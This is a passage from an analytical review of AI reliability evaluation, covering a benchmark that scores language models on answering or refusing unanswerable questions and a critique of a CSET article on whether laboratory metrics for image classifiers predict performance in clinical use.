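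To set the costs, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and had them choose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. They also collected judgments from 25 people on 1,500 of the questions. The models' and people's rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71, so the costs reflect human opinion only roughly.

The overall score, UtilityAUC, works much like AUGRC with penalties added. It ranks the responses by confidence, keeps a growing share of them, treats the rest as refusals and averages the points over all shares. The score ranges from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In the main comparison of 20 models, the only measure of confidence was whether the model had answered or refused.

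These are some of the results. The percentages of wrong and refused answers follow from the published accuracies and answer rates:

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | UtilityAUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 12.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
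| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 22.0% | 17.1% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 82.1% | 0.748 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 0.730 |

GPT-5.6 Sol got more of the answerable questions right than any of the other 19 models, but it ranked well below the Gemini models because it also answered over a third of the questions it should have refused. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5 had almost the same accuracy but different scores.

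Lei and colleagues present this last comparison as evidence that the seriousness of errors matters, but the table suggests a simpler explanation. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave far fewer wrong answers than the other two and refused more of the unanswerable questions, so it would beat them even if all errors counted equally. To isolate the effect of seriousness, they could replace every $L$ with the average and see which models change rank. Their breakdown by subject partly supports their view, since GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most ground to Gemini 3.6 Flash where mistakes were most serious.

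Models also became more accurate but worse at refusing unanswerable questions when they spent more computation on reasoning. With reasoning switched on, MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60% to 74%, but its refusals of unanswerable ones fell from 82% to 58%, and its UtilityAUC dropped from 0.748 to 0.691. The other three models tested showed the same trade-off, although their UtilityAUC stayed about the same or rose slightly.

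A short hint that refusing was allowed raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13 in four models. The hint changes the instructions rather than rewording them, so this result doesn't measure robustness. But it does mean that models can be compared fairly only if they all get the same prompt.

Lei and colleagues also compared the different sources of confidence on 3,000 questions. These are the changes in UtilityAUC for two small models, relative to using only the decision to answer or refuse, without the hint:

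| Source of confidence | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | +0.056 | +0.062 |
| Average token log probability | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| The same, when the prompt also asks for a confidence | +0.068 | +0.051 |
| Agreement among five samples | −0.015 | −0.010 |

Asking for a percentage made the token probabilities more useful, even when the researchers ignored the percentage. Repeated sampling did worst, perhaps because five samples allow only five levels of agreement, which leaves many answers tied. Both models are small, so the ranking of the methods may differ for larger ones.

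### Would better scores make deployed systems more reliable?

An article from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, draws a worrying conclusion from the study by Corso and colleagues, which CSET funded. Its argument has four steps:

1. Developers and regulators often have to judge a system before they can observe it in use, so they rely on laboratory metrics.
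2. In tests of more than 500 image classifiers, most changes to training improved only one metric at a time.
3. Performance in use is one more quality that those metrics do not measure directly, so it too may stay the same when they improve.
4. Regulators should therefore not rely on a single test of "reliability", and should choose metrics to suit each use.

Two choices in Corso and colleagues' analysis weaken the evidence that the metrics are unrelated. They sorted their models into seven groups by training approach and subtracted each group's average before calculating correlations, which removes any gain that an approach produces across all the metrics. Their robustness ratio also removes much of the link between ordinary and shifted accuracy. On two of their three tasks, the raw accuracies lay close to a line.

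Several approaches improved more than one metric. Ensembles raised the study's combined reliability score by 0.12 on average, and fine-tuning pretrained models raised it by about 0.08. The article reports no clear improvement in calibration from data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, but the study reports that calibration improved the most in the best augmented models. Those models were the best of many runs with random settings, so a typical developer might gain less.

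If a new model makes fewer mistakes on a representative sample of a clinic's own photographs, it should also make fewer on next month's photographs, unless something changes. Accuracy on such a sample is therefore more closely related to the clinic's error rate than laboratory metrics are to one another. When the test images come from outside the clinic, it is more convincing to argue by analogy that the metrics are as loosely related to performance in use as they are to one another.

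Medical results support that narrower version. In MVC-Bench, the ranking of calibration methods on familiar images did not predict their ranking on images from another source. Corso and colleagues found that models' calibration on familiar data was related to their calibration under shift for wildlife and satellite pictures, but not for tissue slides from different hospitals. A regulator who certified a medical classifier on one hospital's images would therefore have little reason to expect the same calibration at another hospital.

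None of these studies followed a system after its release, so they can't show how often a better score fails to help patients. A direct test would randomly assign two classifiers that differ on one metric, such as failure AUROC, to similar clinics and count the missed diagnoses. Even without such trials, the advice to choose metrics for each use holds, because it needs only the weaker finding that a good result on one metric does not guarantee a good result on another.
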